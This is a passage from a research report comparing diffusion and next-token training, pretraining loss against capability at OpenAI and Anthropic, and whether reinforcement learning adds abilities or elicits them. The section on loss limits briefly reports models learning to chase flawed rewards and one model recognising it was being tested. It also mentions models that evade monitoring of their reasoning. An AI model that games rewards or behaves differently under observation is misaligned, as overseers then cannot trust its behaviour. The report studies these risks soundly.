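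The 8-billion-parameter LLaDA shows that developers can train a diffusion model of that size without next-token pretraining. Gemma Diffusion, Nemotron Diffusion and the 100-billion-parameter LLaDA are much weaker evidence about the training objective, because they started from models already trained on next-token prediction.

### When text is scarce

The comparison changes when a developer runs out of new text and has to repeat it. In next-token training, the model makes the same 19 predictions each time the 20-token sentence is repeated, and after enough repeats it memorises the answers. Masking can hide any combination of the 20 tokens, so the same sentence allows about a million different exercises. This is a likely reason why masked diffusion models did better than next-token models on limited, repeated data in two 2025 studies, one by Prabhudesai and colleagues and the other by Ni and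 colleagues.

Samuel and Charpentier (2025), in *Dual-Objective Language Models*, tested whether one model could use both objectives at once. They trained 50 models of 470 million parameters, each on 32 billion tokens in total. In some runs all the text was new, and in others the model repeated a smaller collection up to 128 times. They also varied the share of training that went to next-token prediction, with masked diffusion making up the rest. The models then answered nine sets of questions in the ordinary left-to-right way. On the scale below, 0 is random guessing and 100 is perfect:

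| Times the text was used | Next-token only | Best mixture | Next-token share in that mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.1 | 26.9 | 63/64 |
| 32 | 22.0 | 23.9 | 3/4 |
| 128 | 9.4 | 19.1 | 1/8 |

With 128 repetitions of the training text, the mixture scored twice as high as next-token prediction alone. The difference was negligible with new text, and Samuel and Charpentier found that it remained so up to about 16 repetitions. Even then, a small amount of masking helped when the models answered by filling in masks, where those trained mostly on next-token prediction beat those trained only on masked diffusion. This agrees with Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues' finding that next-token prediction prepares a model well for masking.

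The extreme case has mattered little to frontier models so far, since developers still find trillions of tokens to train on. It could matter more for small, highly selected collections, such as textbooks or worked proofs, which a developer may want to repeat many times during training. Samuel and Charpentier expect their conclusions to hold for larger models but did not test any.

### Objective or scale

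A rough calculation suggests that scale accounts for most of the gap in ability between BERT and GPT-3. The larger version of BERT had 340 million parameters and trained on at most about 130 billion tokens, counting repeats. At six operations per parameter per token, its training took no more than 2.7 × 10²⁰ operations. GPT-3's pretraining took about 3.1 × 10²³, more than 1,000 times as many. That ratio is far larger than the highest compute penalty Wang and colleagues measured for masked diffusion in 2026, which was 17.8 times. The comparison is imperfect because they tested diffusion models rather than BERT, at budgets far below GPT-3's. But masked prediction would have to become much less efficient at larger scale to explain most of the gap.

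The training objective probably explains why next-token models grew so much larger than models like BERT. A next-token model could write, follow instructions in a prompt and run cheaply, so making it larger made it a better product. A larger BERT was a better classifier, but small classifiers were often good enough. According to Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues, most pretrained BERT-type models still have fewer than 1 billion parameters. So next-token prediction was important mainly because it made scaling worthwhile. It also made scaling several times cheaper, which matters when a training run costs many millions of dollars.

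A direct test would be to train a next-token model and a masked diffusion model from scratch on the same new text, using several amounts of computing power, up to nearly as much as frontier models use. Both would then get the same SFT and reinforcement learning, and be tested on mathematics, programming and open-ended writing with equal computing power per answer. A third model would use masked diffusion with enough extra computing power to match the next-token model's loss. If it also matched the next-token model's test results, the objective would affect only how much computing power a given ability requires. If it still did worse, the next-token model would have learned something that the loss doesn't measure. Comparing the 8-billion-parameter LLaDA with another developer's next-token model can't replace this experiment, because the two would also differ in their data and post-training.

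## How much models improve when pretraining loss stays the same

OpenAI's and Anthropic's models became much more capable during periods when their pretraining loss, which measures how well the base model predicts text, barely changed. Pretraining therefore doesn't explain all of their improvement. Outsiders could not check this for the leading American models until November 2026, when OpenAI published loss figures going back to GPT-3.5. Anthropic published its own on 4 December.

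### OpenAI's loss figures

Pachocki published the pretraining loss of 13 OpenAI base models. OpenAI measured each loss on the same held-out text from its own codebase. Code is more predictable than prose, so the losses are far below the 1.94 that the Chinchilla formula gave for general text. The table shows the values for six models, as reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. The table's scores are on the AECI, Anthropic's in-house version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

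| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Internal model, November 2026 | 0.732 | – |

A model's loss would be about 0.90 if it gave every correct token a probability of 40.5%, and about 0.76 if it gave each one 47%.

The clearest test is GPT-4o and o3, whose pretraining losses differ by 0.002, so o3's base model typically gave the correct token a probability only 0.2% higher in relative terms. Yet o3 scored 22 points more. By the rough rule that five points double the time horizon, o3 can handle tasks about 20 times as long.

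Lorica credits much of this gain to reinforcement learning. This is very likely correct, since o3 was a reasoning model and GPT-4o was not. But a gain at an unchanged loss includes the effects of everything the loss doesn't capture, such as supervised fine-tuning (SFT), longer answers and any mid-training after OpenAI measured the loss.

GPT-4.5's base model predicted code better than o3's, but the finished GPT-4.5 scored 12 points lower than o3. Loss was still informative when OpenAI compared two non-reasoning models, since GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than GPT-4o and a higher score.

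### A flat stretch and a steep fall

Cotra and Denain fitted two joined straight lines to OpenAI's losses, leaving out the internal model. Loss falls by 0.022 a year until the lines meet in February 2026, and by 0.156 a year after that.

Between GPT-4 (March 2023) and GPT-5.2 (December 2025), the first line drops by only 0.06. Over the same 33 months, OpenAI's score on the public ECI rose from 126 to 152 (GPT-5.2's score in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*). Mowshowitz concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models, except for GPT-4.5, because it was larger.

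"Almost entirely" may be too strong, because a small fall in loss can accompany a noticeable gain in score. GPT-4.5's loss was only 0.028 below GPT-4o's, but it scored 10 points higher. Comparing GPT-4o with o3 gives better evidence than looking at the whole period, because the loss hardly changed between them.

From February to November 2026, the second line drops by about 0.12, twice as much in nine months as the first line dropped in those 33 months. 机器之心 reports METR's finding that loss began falling roughly 4 to 10 times faster, while the ECI showed no acceleration on that scale. If loss translated into ability at a fixed rate, ability would have accelerated just as sharply.

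The AECI scores support the same conclusion. From GPT-4o to GPT-4.5, OpenAI's score rose by 10 points while loss fell by 0.028. At that rate, the 0.141 fall in loss from o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra would have raised the score by about 50 points, even with no improvement in post-training. It rose by 27. Either something other than lower loss contributed to GPT-4.5's 10-point gain, or later reductions in loss on this text raised the score less per unit.

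### Anthropic's curve

Kaplan replied to Pachocki by publishing Anthropic's losses since the first Claude. Faisal (2026) points out in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that the level of these losses can't be compared with OpenAI's, because each company uses its own test data and units. Only the shapes of the two curves can be compared. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in November, although 机器之心 dates its launch to September.

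| Model | Date | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 | – |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | October 2024 | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | August 2026 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
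| Internal model | August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Internal model | September 2026 | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Internal model | November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

The three Sonnet models show the same pattern as GPT-4o and o3. Their losses are the same to three decimal places, but the score rose by 10.5 points in eight months. Most of the rise came with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the first of the three that could reason at length before answering.

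Loss and score track each other less closely in the 2026 models. From Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, the loss fell by 0.002 and the score rose by 4.7 points. From Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2, the loss fell by 0.011, more than five times as much, but the score rose by a similar 4.8 points. Opus 5.5 scored higher than the internal model from August, although its loss was higher. Over a longer span, lower loss does go with higher scores, and the November internal model has both the lowest loss and the highest score.

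Anthropic's loss fell by about 0.020 a year between Claude 1 and Mythos Preview, and by about 0.043 a year between Mythos Preview and the November internal model. This is a milder change than the 2026 plunge 机器之心 describes. The second figure exaggerates the change, because an internal model appears on the chart months before a released model of the same quality would. The first average could also hide a sudden drop between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Mythos Preview. Still, nothing in these values resembles OpenAI's sevenfold change.

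Kaplan interprets a low loss as guaranteeing a minimum level of ability, but doesn't take a high loss to rule out greater ability. A developer with a good base model will get a good finished model unless it makes a serious mistake afterwards, but reinforcement learning may still produce a very good finished model from an ordinary base model. The OpenAI figures are consistent with this, although they cover so few models that the minimum is only a rule of thumb.

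### A regression on open-weight models

Comparing two models with the same loss requires finding such a pair. Ivanov used regression to estimate the gain at a fixed loss from models whose losses differ. His 19 reasoning models have between 8 billion and 1 trillion parameters, and their developers have published both the finished models and the base models. The fitted formula has the form

ECI = constant + b × (loss of the base model) + c × (release date in years).

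Ivanov adjusted the losses for differences in vocabulary and measured them on text newer than any of the models' training data. The coefficient b measures how much the score changes with loss among models released at the same time. The coefficient c measures how much higher a model tends to score than one released a year earlier with an equally good base model.

The estimate of c is 6.9 points a year, with a 95% interval from 4.8 to 9.0. Ivanov applied Epoch AI's method for frontier trends to open-weight models and found that the best of them improved by 13.3 points a year. Dividing 6.9 by 13.3 gives 52%, with an interval from 35% to 75%. On this estimate, about half of the yearly improvement in open-weight reasoning models would have happened even if loss had not fallen.

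Minor changes to the method made little difference. Restricting the data to a single developer could change the result more, although every interval still included 52%.

The formula accounts for 90% of the variation in scores, but its split between the effects of pretraining loss and date is not exact. Later models generally have lower losses, which makes the two effects hard to separate. If the measured loss is only a noisy indicator of base-model quality, the date coefficient will include some of the improvement that came from pretraining. The ratio also compares different groups, since 6.9 comes from all 19 models and 13.3 from the record-setters.

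Whether the result carries over to closed models is a separate problem, and Ivanov calls it "far from given". The rates at the closed laboratories look higher:

| Comparison | Change in loss | Gain in points | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o to o3 (11 months) | −0.002 | 22 | 24 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 3.7 Sonnet (8 months) | 0 | 10.5 | 16 |
| Claude Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 (2 months) | −0.002 | 4.7 | 28 |
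| Ivanov's regression (18 months of releases) | held fixed | – | 6.9 |

The top two rows include the step from an ordinary model to a reasoning model, which a developer can take only once. Ivanov's sample leaves that step out because every model in it already reasons. The Fable row avoids the problem but covers only two models released about two months apart, so its yearly rate is very rough. Open-weight developers also have less computing power for reinforcement learning than the leading laboratory, which would slow their gains at a fixed loss. But they can train on answers from stronger models, which the leading laboratory can't do, and that would speed up their gains.

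### Doubts about the measurement

The steep fall in OpenAI's loss was measured on one test text. According to Mowshowitz, Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is a measurement artefact, and OpenAI concedes that it had little held-out data. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the fall but does not rule it out.

Testing on code may have distorted OpenAI's result. OpenAI has put more weight on programming in recent training, so its newer models might predict code much better and other text only a little better. Ivanov's data make this somewhat less likely, since the split between loss and date was about the same on code as on other text. However, single datasets agreed less well than these broad collections, and OpenAI's test is closer to a single dataset. OpenAI's codebase also has a house style, and if recent OpenAI models helped to write the held-out code, later models may predict it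 unusually well.

Mowshowitz notes a concern that OpenAI's graph may not correct for differences in vocabulary size. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, and OpenAI moved to about 200,000 with GPT-4o. A larger vocabulary has longer tokens, which are harder to predict.

Suppose the new vocabulary needs 5% fewer tokens for the same code (an invented figure). A loss of 0.904 per new token would then equal 0.904 × 0.95 = 0.859 per old token, so the change would have hidden an improvement of 0.045 between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Adding that to the first line's drop of 0.06 from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2 would raise the early rate from 0.022 to about 0.038 a year. The rate in 2026 would still be four times as high. The change of vocabulary could therefore make the flat stretch look flatter than it was, but it can't explain the later fall, and it doesn't affect the comparison between GPT-4o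 and o3 if both used the newer vocabulary.

### Catching up or speeding up

If the fall is real, it could mean that pretraining research has become much faster, or that OpenAI solved a problem that had been holding it back. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, argues for the second explanation and criticises METR for leaving it out. According to the post, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described Spud, a base model from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. That date is close to the bend in METR's fit.

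gw proposes that OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied two years of accumulated improvements, and then scaled up quickly because it already had far more computing power than its old models had used. By outside estimates, the largest training runs take three to four months, so one or two further scale-ups would fit in the five or six months that gw estimates between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra. gw offers this as the default explanation that other explanations should have to beat, not as an established fact.

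Mowshowitz observes that GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 have similar losses, which fits the account. OpenAI reached that level in early 2025 with GPT-4.5, a very large model, then went back to base models with higher losses and didn't reach it again until 2026. Part of the drop in loss on the graph is therefore a return to the level of GPT-4.5.

The two explanations lead to different forecasts. From GPT-4o in May 2024 to GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, loss fell by 0.143, or 0.057 a year. If OpenAI was catching up, that average is a better guide to future progress than 0.156 a year, though it is still more than twice the earlier rate. OpenAI's internal model doesn't show which explanation is right. Its loss is 0.029 below GPT-6.2 Astra's, which is about ten weeks of progress at the faster rate and six months at the slower one, but the time between the two models is hard to define because one is still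 in the laboratory and the other has been released.

Raschka would like to see the same losses plotted against the computing power used in training, to distinguish companies that use more of it from those that train more efficiently. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish provided part of this information on the day of Kaplan's article, disclosing that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took far less. That limit is only about ten times the computing power used to pretrain DeepSeek V4 Pro. Kaplan attributes recent progress more to better methods than to larger training runs. Kaplan still considers computing power essential, but says much of it goes into experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

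### One speed-up at each company

OpenAI's ability score began to rise faster in 2024, when its pretraining loss was flat, and the loss didn't begin to fall faster until 2026. Reinforcement learning is a good explanation for the faster rise in ability but can't explain the faster fall in loss.

It is less clear why ability did not speed up again in 2026. The returns from reinforcement learning may have been shrinking by then, as Ord had forecast, while better pretraining made up the difference. The overall pace would then look steady even though its source had changed. OpenAI's published figures are compatible with this explanation but aren't enough to test it, because they don't include the losses and scores of the same base models with different amounts of reinforcement learning.

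Anthropic's scores began rising faster only in late 2025, so nostalgebraist concludes that the frontier's acceleration in 2024 came from OpenAI. Each company's pace of improvement roughly doubled once, but the frontier's pace did not quadruple. Anthropic now leads partly because it was improving slightly faster than OpenAI before either company sped up.

Many observers attribute Anthropic's break to coding agents that help its staff develop new models. nostalgebraist suggests that it may instead have the same cause as OpenAI's break in 2024, large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, which arrived a year later at Anthropic. Agents were too weak in 2024 to explain OpenAI's break, so explaining both breaks by reinforcement learning would be simpler than giving each a separate cause.

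Anthropic's losses are some evidence that reinforcement learning isn't the only cause. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Fable 5, the score rose by 29 points and the loss fell from 0.279 to 0.250 after eight months without change. Mythos Preview also began a new and larger family of models. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart of Anthropic's scores in several ways and found that a jump with the first Mythos model, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one, matched the points quite well. Such a jump would be a gain from pretraining. The steeper slope could come from reinforcement learning, help from AI agents, or both. Each company has too few data points to distinguish these explanations.

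### What this means for limits on loss

Pachocki published the figures to support a policy under which laboratories would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. Each laboratory would promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor its models had reached a set milestone. Loss is useful for setting these limits because it summarises broad ability in one number, it does not saturate as benchmarks do, and laboratories can measure it before reinforcement learning begins.

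The main objection to limiting pretraining loss is that models can improve without lowering it. A limit set just below o3's loss would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Ivanov estimates that with loss frozen, a developer of open-weight models would need about 17 months instead of nine to gain ten points. Ivanov thinks a limit might be worthwhile because it would roughly halve the pace of progress. The slowdown would be smaller if closed laboratories improve faster at a fixed loss, as the Claude and GPT comparisons suggest. It would be larger if reinforcement learning soon runs into diminishing returns on an unchanging base model.

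Kaplan raises two further objections, which 机器之心 describes in detail. A developer under a limit could make its loss look worse with almost no downside, for example by changing how it lowers the learning rate at the end of training or by using a different training objective, such as text diffusion. Customers don't pay for low loss, so nobody would notice. By contrast, making a model look weaker on a capability index would require selling a worse product or lying about the results.

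A limit would also push laboratories towards smaller base models with much heavier reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks could be more dangerous. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and a flaw in the reward of one can teach a model to chase scores or to misbehave. In Anthropic's automated tests of four models that went through post-training at about the same time, those built on stronger base models misbehaved less. The misalignment score, where lower is better, was 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan calls this result preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 was also the most likely of the four to recognise that it was being tested, so its good behaviour may not be representative.

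A contrary safety argument is that pretraining should be limited so that people can monitor models' reasoning. OpenAI has found that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning. Kaplan accepts the finding but replies that the models doing the monitoring will improve too. This reply holds only if the monitors improve at least as fast as the models they watch, which loss figures can't show.

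Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add three measurements: a capability index after post-training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. This would close the gap that o3 exposed, where a model improves in ways that pretraining loss doesn't show. Lorica mentions another gap, which is that laboratories could use any temporary limit to find better training methods, then make a larger leap when it is lifted.

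Choosing between these policies requires knowing how much each stage adds, and the laboratories could find out more directly than by comparing released models. They have kept old base models, so they could give an old one the newest post-training and a new one the old post-training. Suppose that the scores came out as follows (the numbers are invented):

| | 2025 post-training | 2026 post-training |
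|---|---|---|
| 2025 base model | 150 | 158 |
| 2026 base model | 157 | 172 |

Better post-training alone adds 8 points and a better base model alone adds 7, but together they add 22. The extra 7 points appear only when a laboratory has both. A limit that froze the base model would allow 8 of the 22 points and prevent 14, twice the 7 that a better base model adds alone. Ivanov's formula can't capture this interaction because it assumes that a later release date adds the same number of points at every level of loss.

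Laboratories would also need to publish losses on several kinds of text, per byte instead of per token, along with the computing power used at each stage. Some of this evidence already exists but is secret. Anthropic gave METR's evaluators extensive access for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), then redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. OpenAI and Anthropic have since committed to accepting outside evaluators who work inside the company. Such evaluators could check the results of an experiment like this one without publishing the methods behind it.

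## Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities or brings out existing ones

When a model improves without a change in pretraining loss, the improvement comes from later training. That training may have taught the model new abilities, or it may only have made the model more reliable at things its base model could already do occasionally, which is called elicitation. The difference affects how far reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) can improve models. If RLVR only elicits existing abilities, the gains run out once a model reliably solves everything its base model could solve occasionally, and further progress has to come from better base models.

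### Success in many attempts

Ordinary test scores can't separate the two cases. Suppose that a base model solves a problem in 1% of its attempts, and that RLVR raises this to 60%. In a test with one attempt per problem, the model seems to have acquired a skill. Researchers therefore also measure *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then

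pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

| Attempts (k) | Base model (p = 1%) | After RLVR (p = 60%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 60% |
| 16 | 15% | over 99.9% |
| 128 | 72% | over 99.9% |
| 256 | 92% | over 99.9% |

With 256 attempts the base model nearly always finds a solution, so the training raised the odds of something it could already do.

A benchmark's pass@k is the average, over its problems, of the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and training can raise it at small k while lowering it at large k. On a benchmark of two problems, for example, a base model might solve one in 10% of attempts and the other in 1%. After training, it might solve the easier one in 90% of attempts and never solve the harder one. Its pass@1 would rise from 5.5% to 45%. But the trained model's pass@k could never exceed 50%, while the base model's would pass 50% at k = 18 and reach 96% at k = 256.

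### Base models that overtake their trained versions

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in real models. They compared public base models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family and Meta's Llama 3.1 with versions trained by RLVR. The trained models did better with one attempt on all six mathematics benchmarks, but the base models overtook them at tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems at 128 attempts. Results were similar for programming and visual reasoning.

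In one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 steadily fell. On another benchmark, training increased both the number of problems the model solved almost every time and the number it never solved, which shows how pass@1 can rise while pass@256 falls. On AIME 2024, the base model could also solve nearly every problem that the trained model could solve.

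A weakness of this test is that it counts lucky guesses as successes. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing has a 23% chance of solving a given problem at least once in 256 attempts, and a 64% chance in 1,024. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the hardest problems, those with a success rate below 5%. On AIME, they found valid reasoning for five of the six base-model successes they could judge, and for four of the trained model's six. These numbers are small, but guessing can't explain the whole result, because the base models also caught up in programming, where a solution has to pass a set of tests and is very hard to guess.

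They also argue that the trained model's solutions were already among those its base model would write, because the base model gave them high probability. This evidence is thinner because it comes from 16 answers to each of two problems. By contrast, a Qwen model in the same study that was fine-tuned on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1 beat its base model at every number of attempts, so a small model can acquire new abilities after pretraining when it has a stronger model to copy.

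The study's main limit is that the public training runs it covers were small. Yue and colleagues leave open whether much more RLVR would eventually enable a model to surpass its base model. Increasing the number of attempts per training problem from 8 to 32 already raised pass@k slightly.

### Gains from random rewards

If RLVR mostly brings out existing behaviour, the rewards may not need to be accurate. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, with five different rewards. Before this training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

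| What earned the reward | Gain (points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The answer the model gave most often before training | 27.1 |
| A chosen wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer inside a box | 13.8 |

A reward decided by coin toss carries no information about mathematics, so the ability behind the 21.4-point gain was already in the model. Shao and colleagues noticed that Qwen2.5-Math often writes its working as a Python program, which it can't run. Before training, it did this in 65% of its answers, and those answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the others. Training with any of the spurious rewards raised the share of Python answers to around 90% or more.

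This switch explains only part of the gain. If the two accuracy rates had stayed the same, writing Python in every answer would have raised the score to 60.9%, a gain of 11.5 points. The other 10 or so points must come from something else, such as more consistent choices within each kind of answer.

In the revised paper, released in February 2026, Shao and colleagues trace the effect of random rewards to how the training algorithm, GRPO, limits changes in a token's probability. Each update can change the probability by only a set proportion, for example 20% of its current value in either direction. A token with a probability of 90% can't reach an upper limit of 108%, so the upper limit holds back only less likely tokens. With random rewards, increases and decreases in probability would otherwise cancel out, so this imbalance can favour whatever the model already tends to write.

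The result depended heavily on the model family. Llama 3 and OLMo 2 improved little with spurious rewards, and some versions got worse. One possible reason is that they had not learned a habit in pretraining that was both common and helpful. Another is contamination. According to the review *Checking the Checkers* (2026), Qwen2.5-Math-7B could correctly complete 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems after seeing the first 60% of each, while Llama 3.1 8B managed 3.8%. The Qwen model had probably seen many of these problems in training. On a clean benchmark, only correct rewards gave it stable gains. On AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the models, spurious rewards changed Qwen's score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points, and correct rewards did clearly better.

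Contamination may not be the full explanation either. Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *Exploration vs Exploitation* that spurious rewards can help even without contamination. They find that the limit on updates makes a model's output more predictable, but that predictability alone isn't enough to improve the model. The wording of the prompt also matters. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained a version of OLMo 2 with random rewards on "questions" made of random tokens, and the results differed sharply depending on whether the prompt included an ordinary mathematics instruction.

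Chandak, Goel and Prabhu object that this and several other studies of RLVR understate how good the base models are. Putting a few worked examples in the prompt requires no training and can raise a base model's score considerably, so a trained model should at least beat that score before researchers claim that training improved its reasoning. A large gain by Qwen2.5-Math on an older benchmark is therefore weak evidence of new ability, whatever reward was used in training. The 2026 conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends that researchers test several model families and include a run with spurious rewards as a control.

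### Better sampling without training

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tried to match RLVR without any training, by changing how they sampled answers from a base model. Their method raises the probability of each complete answer to a power, here 4, and samples in proportion to the result, which favours answers that were already likely.

Suppose a model can begin a solution with step A, which has a 40% probability and one possible continuation, or step B, which has a 60% probability and three equally likely continuations. The full solution through A has a probability of 0.4, and each of the three through B has a probability of 0.2. The method raises these probabilities to the fourth power, giving 0.0256 and 0.0016, so it takes A 84% of the time. The usual way to make output less random is to lower the *temperature*, which applies the power to each token separately. At the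 first step, this uses the fourth powers of 0.4 and 0.6, so it takes A only 16% of the time because it doesn't account for the continuations.

No program can list every possible answer, so the method works by revision. It writes a block of text, picks a random point, rewrites everything after it, and keeps the old or the new version with odds that depend mainly on how probable the base model finds each. Then it repeats the process. On MATH-500 this took about nine times as many tokens as writing one answer. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B:

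| Method | MATH-500 | HumanEval (programming) |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 49.6% | 32.9% |
| Base model, low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% |
| Base model, power sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% |
| After RLVR on mathematics | 78.5% | 53.7% |

Karan and Du conclude that base models reason much better than ordinary sampling reveals. However, lowering the temperature produced 19.4 of the 25.2 points that their method gained on MATH-500. Training the same model with random rewards gained a similar 21.4 points on that benchmark. The two studies may have used different prompts and settings, but the comparison supports the complaint that base models' performance is understated.

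Power sampling fails on harder problems. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 120 AIME problems with Qwen3-4B-Base. The base model solved 10.0% of them per attempt, and RLVR raised this to 19.3%. Power sampling brought no consistent gain over always taking the most probable token. It also left more answers unfinished or stuck in repetition.

They then let the base model write, but replaced its token with the trained model's choice wherever the two models' top choices differed. These replacements changed only 4% of positions and recovered 90.5% of the gain. Making the base model start with "Alright", as the trained model does, recovered 35% by itself. Most of the rest came from later replacements. Using the base model's own top choice at the same kinds of position helped much less, so the gain depended on which tokens the trained model chose.

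This makes the meaning of elicitation more precise. The base model could do nearly all of the work, as the similar token counts for human feedback would suggest, but it couldn't reliably make the few choices that steered a solution. Strengthening its existing preferences would not have fixed that. Whether learning to make those choices counts as a new ability is partly a matter of definition. Zhang, Lu and colleagues found that the hybrid also solved more problems than the trained model in 256 attempts (67.5% against 61.4%), which suggests that RLVR had removed some useful variety along with the bad choices.

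### Longer training and harder problems

ProRL, a 2025 NVIDIA project, tested whether longer reinforcement learning could add abilities rather than just bring out existing ones. NVIDIA's *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL* reports that prolonged training could expand the range of problems a model could solve. But after thousands of updates, the gains shrank, and performance stalled or began to decline. The clearest gains were on synthetic reasoning tasks that the base models did badly on. ProRL is therefore evidence that RLVR can add abilities where pretraining left a gap, but weaker evidence that it can do so in mathematics and programming, which are common in pretraining text.

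*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) attributes standard RLVR's failure to move beyond the base model's range to the lack of reward from problems the model never solves. NVIDIA's BroRL addresses this by making many more attempts at each problem. At a success rate of one in a thousand, a group of 512 attempts contains a success 40% of the time, whereas a group of 16 almost never does. Another approach is a curriculum, which moves to harder problems as the model improves, so that the model can solve some of them at each stage.

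### Combining known skills

New abilities may also come from combining old ones. A model might be able to reverse a word and to double each of its letters, but fail to do one and then the other. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues taught models individual functions like these, then used reinforcement learning to train them on combinations. The models could then handle combinations that they had not seen and that the base model couldn't manage. The skill also carried over to a different task if the model already knew that task's basic operations. Next-token training on the same data produced neither result. This is the best evidence that reinforcement learning can teach something general that imitation doesn't, although the tasks were artificial and much simpler than writing a proof or a large program.

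*OMEGA* (2025) seems to contradict Yuan and colleagues' result. Reinforcement learning on separate mathematical skills often raised accuracy on each skill above 69%, yet the models usually failed on problems that needed two skills together. Accuracy stayed near zero on problems that required a different kind of solution. The training data can explain the disagreement, because Yuan and colleagues rewarded combinations of skills while OMEGA's training left them out. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) supports this explanation. It found that training on combined tasks also improves the individual skills, but training on individual skills may not be enough for combinations.

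Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, controlled which methods a model knew before reinforcement learning. They invented an arithmetic with 11 numbers and unfamiliar symbols, and gave a small Qwen model two kinds of problem. The first kind, applying a list of operations to a known number, suits working forwards. The second, finding an unknown starting number from the result, suits working backwards.

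Researchers fine-tuned one copy of a model on forward solutions, one on backward solutions and one on a random mixture. All three solved about 80% of short problems. With reinforcement learning on longer problems, the forward-only copy levelled off at about 60% and the backward-only copy at about 50%, but the copy trained on both methods rose above 95%. It had learned which method to use for which problem, while the copies trained on one method never acquired the other.

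In this experiment, reinforcement learning selected among methods the model already knew and made them more reliable on longer problems, but it did not produce a new method. The same selection may explain why "wait" and "check" became so common in R1-Zero's reasoning. If rechecking a step helps on the training problems, reinforcement learning will make the habit more frequent, even though pretraining supplied it. The experiment used only about 1,000 training problems and at most 1,000 updates, so it can't rule out that a longer run would find a new method.

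### Training from scratch on arithmetic

All the experiments with public models are limited because nobody outside the developer knows exactly what the base model was trained on. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, 2025) avoided this limitation by training models of 100 million parameters from scratch on generated word problems. They set the difficulty by the number of arithmetic operations, and counted an answer as correct only if every step was right, to exclude lucky guesses.

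Pretraining covered problems with 2 to 10 operations. At 11 to 14 operations the base model still succeeded occasionally in 128 attempts, and at 15 to 20 it almost never did. The researchers then ran reinforcement learning on problems from different ranges:

- On problems with 2 to 10 operations, pass@1 rose but pass@128 didn't, whichever range the reinforcement learning had used. This is the elicitation result.
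- When the reinforcement learning used problems with 11 to 14 operations, pass@128 rose on problems of that length and also on those with 15 to 20. In the best case it rose by 42 percentage points.
- Training on problems that were already easy, or on those with 17 to 20 operations, did not extend the model's range in the same way.

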